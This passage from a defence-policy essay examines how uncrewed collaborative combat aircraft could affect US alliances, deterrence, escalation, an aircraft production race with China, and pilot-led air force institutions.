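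Building a whole aircraft avoids this but takes years, and a small production run makes every part expensive. The German plan to put European mission software in the Valkyrie is a sensible compromise. The ally keeps control of the software, which may be the more valuable half, and can write its own rules for when the aircraft may fire. The American standard that separates software from airframes could make such arrangements common if Washington allows allies to use it freely. None of this requires uncrewed aircraft to replace crewed ones.

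Allies also care where American aircraft are based. In the 2025 wargame, both teams moved many of their forces away from Japan and the Philippines to escape Chinese missiles. Gunzinger and Penney fear that the Air Force could lose the ability to fight beside those allies. CCAs at small forward sites could keep some American air power nearby when crewed squadrons leave. But uncrewed aircraft may not reassure an ally if the American pilots have gone home.

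### Deterrence and the decision to use force

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, argued in 1966 that the small American garrison in West Berlin deterred the Soviet Union because its soldiers would die in an attack, and the United States could then hardly stay out of the war. A squadron of CCAs has a much weaker effect of this kind, or none. An attack would still endanger its mechanics, but there would be fewer of them.

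Uncrewed aircraft might make America's threat to defend Taiwan more believable. Clark and Patt cite a wargame in which China destroyed 200 to 500 American aircraft in about three weeks, and suggest that a president who expected such losses might decline to defend Taiwan. With fewer pilots at risk, the president might be more willing to fight, and China would have to take that into account. The effect is limited because most of those aircraft were destroyed on the ground, where missiles also kill the people who repair and refuel them.

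The same readiness could make unnecessary wars more likely. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that American operations in Libya didn't count as "hostilities" under the law that limits wars without Congress's approval, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. A government that could fight an air war without sending pilots over enemy territory could use that argument far more often.

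Fewer deaths may also keep a clash from escalating. In wargames reported in 2022 by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security professionals responded with more restraint when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. Leaders might therefore start more confrontations but escalate fewer of them. An opponent who expects that restraint may also shoot down drones more freely. There is too little evidence to say which effect would be larger, and the wargame results may not fully apply to CCAs, which are more valuable than most drones.

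All these effects would be modest if only the weak claim is true. A pilot who directs CCAs from 80 kilometres behind them is safer than one flying in front, but can still be killed or captured, so a president would still hesitate to use force. If the strong claim is true, a government could send a whole formation without risking any aircrew, and would hesitate much less.

Walton and Patt warn that highly vulnerable aircraft parked at forward bases near China could tempt it to attack first in a crisis. This applies to collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) as much as to crewed jets. Dozens of CCAs in the open would be a valuable target, and China might expect a milder response if its attack destroyed machines and killed few people.

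### A race in numbers

China could respond to American CCAs by building more of its own, and it has more factories to build them. Gunzinger and Penney expect China's air force to buy more than 250 combat aircraft a year through 2027. The Congressional Budget Office expects the US Air Force to receive 48 F-35As a year in the 2030s. Adding the 117 CCAs a year it might need to reach its 2032 goal would bring the US Air Force much closer to China's rate, but only if China built few uncrewed fighters.

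All three schools think that the United States should avoid a race to match China aircraft for aircraft. Gunzinger and colleagues would rather use CCAs to disrupt Chinese defences than to fight a war of attrition. They also report that China has fitted some of its old J-6 fighters with automatic controls to serve as decoys. These decoys cost China little because it already owns the jets, so it would willingly lose one for every missile that a CCA fires.

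The race can begin even if only the weak claim is true, but the number of pilots would still limit it, because each side would need trained people to direct its uncrewed aircraft. If the strong claim is true, that limit would disappear. The number of aircraft each side could use would then depend on its factories, missiles and bases, and China would gain more than the United States because it is short of experienced pilots. American advocates of fully autonomous fighters should therefore hope that American software stays well ahead of China's.

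China's extra aircraft would help it less in an invasion if neither side could control the air. China could use them more easily in a long blockade or bombardment campaign, where it wouldn't have to land an army in the first few days.

### Air forces led by pilots

Pilots run most air forces, and the weak claim suits them because it keeps crewed aircraft central and gives each pilot more aircraft to command. The strong claim threatens their jobs and the experience on which their authority rests. Pilots may be right that CCAs will help them but never replace them, but they would probably say this whether or not it was true.

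Gunzinger and colleagues warn their own profession against using CCAs only as helpers, which they compare to French tank policy before 1940. France had about as many tanks as Germany but used them mainly to support infantry, while Germany massed them for rapid attacks. The players in 2023 likewise wanted some CCAs to fight together without a crewed jet leading them. Yet Gunzinger and colleagues insist that the need for crewed fighters will not fall. If groups of CCAs can do some missions alone, at least part of the money for crewed jets should eventually move to CCAs.

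An air force can make that shift easier by changing how it promotes officers. Ambitious officers will avoid autonomous fighter squadrons if commanding one does less for their careers than commanding an F-35 squadron. Even the weak claim requires this change, because good officers have to work out how to use the aircraft whether or not pilots stay in charge. The strong claim would also require the service to promote people who had never flown a fighter to its highest posts, and to close squadrons that its current leaders once commanded.

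The Air Force could also run better tests. It could give three teams the same budget and mission, one with only crewed fighters, one with a mix and one with only CCAs, and have people with no stake in the result run the comparison. Neither of the Mitchell games did this. Pilots should take part because they know things about air combat that engineers don't, but they shouldn't be the only judges of whether the Air Force still needs pilots.
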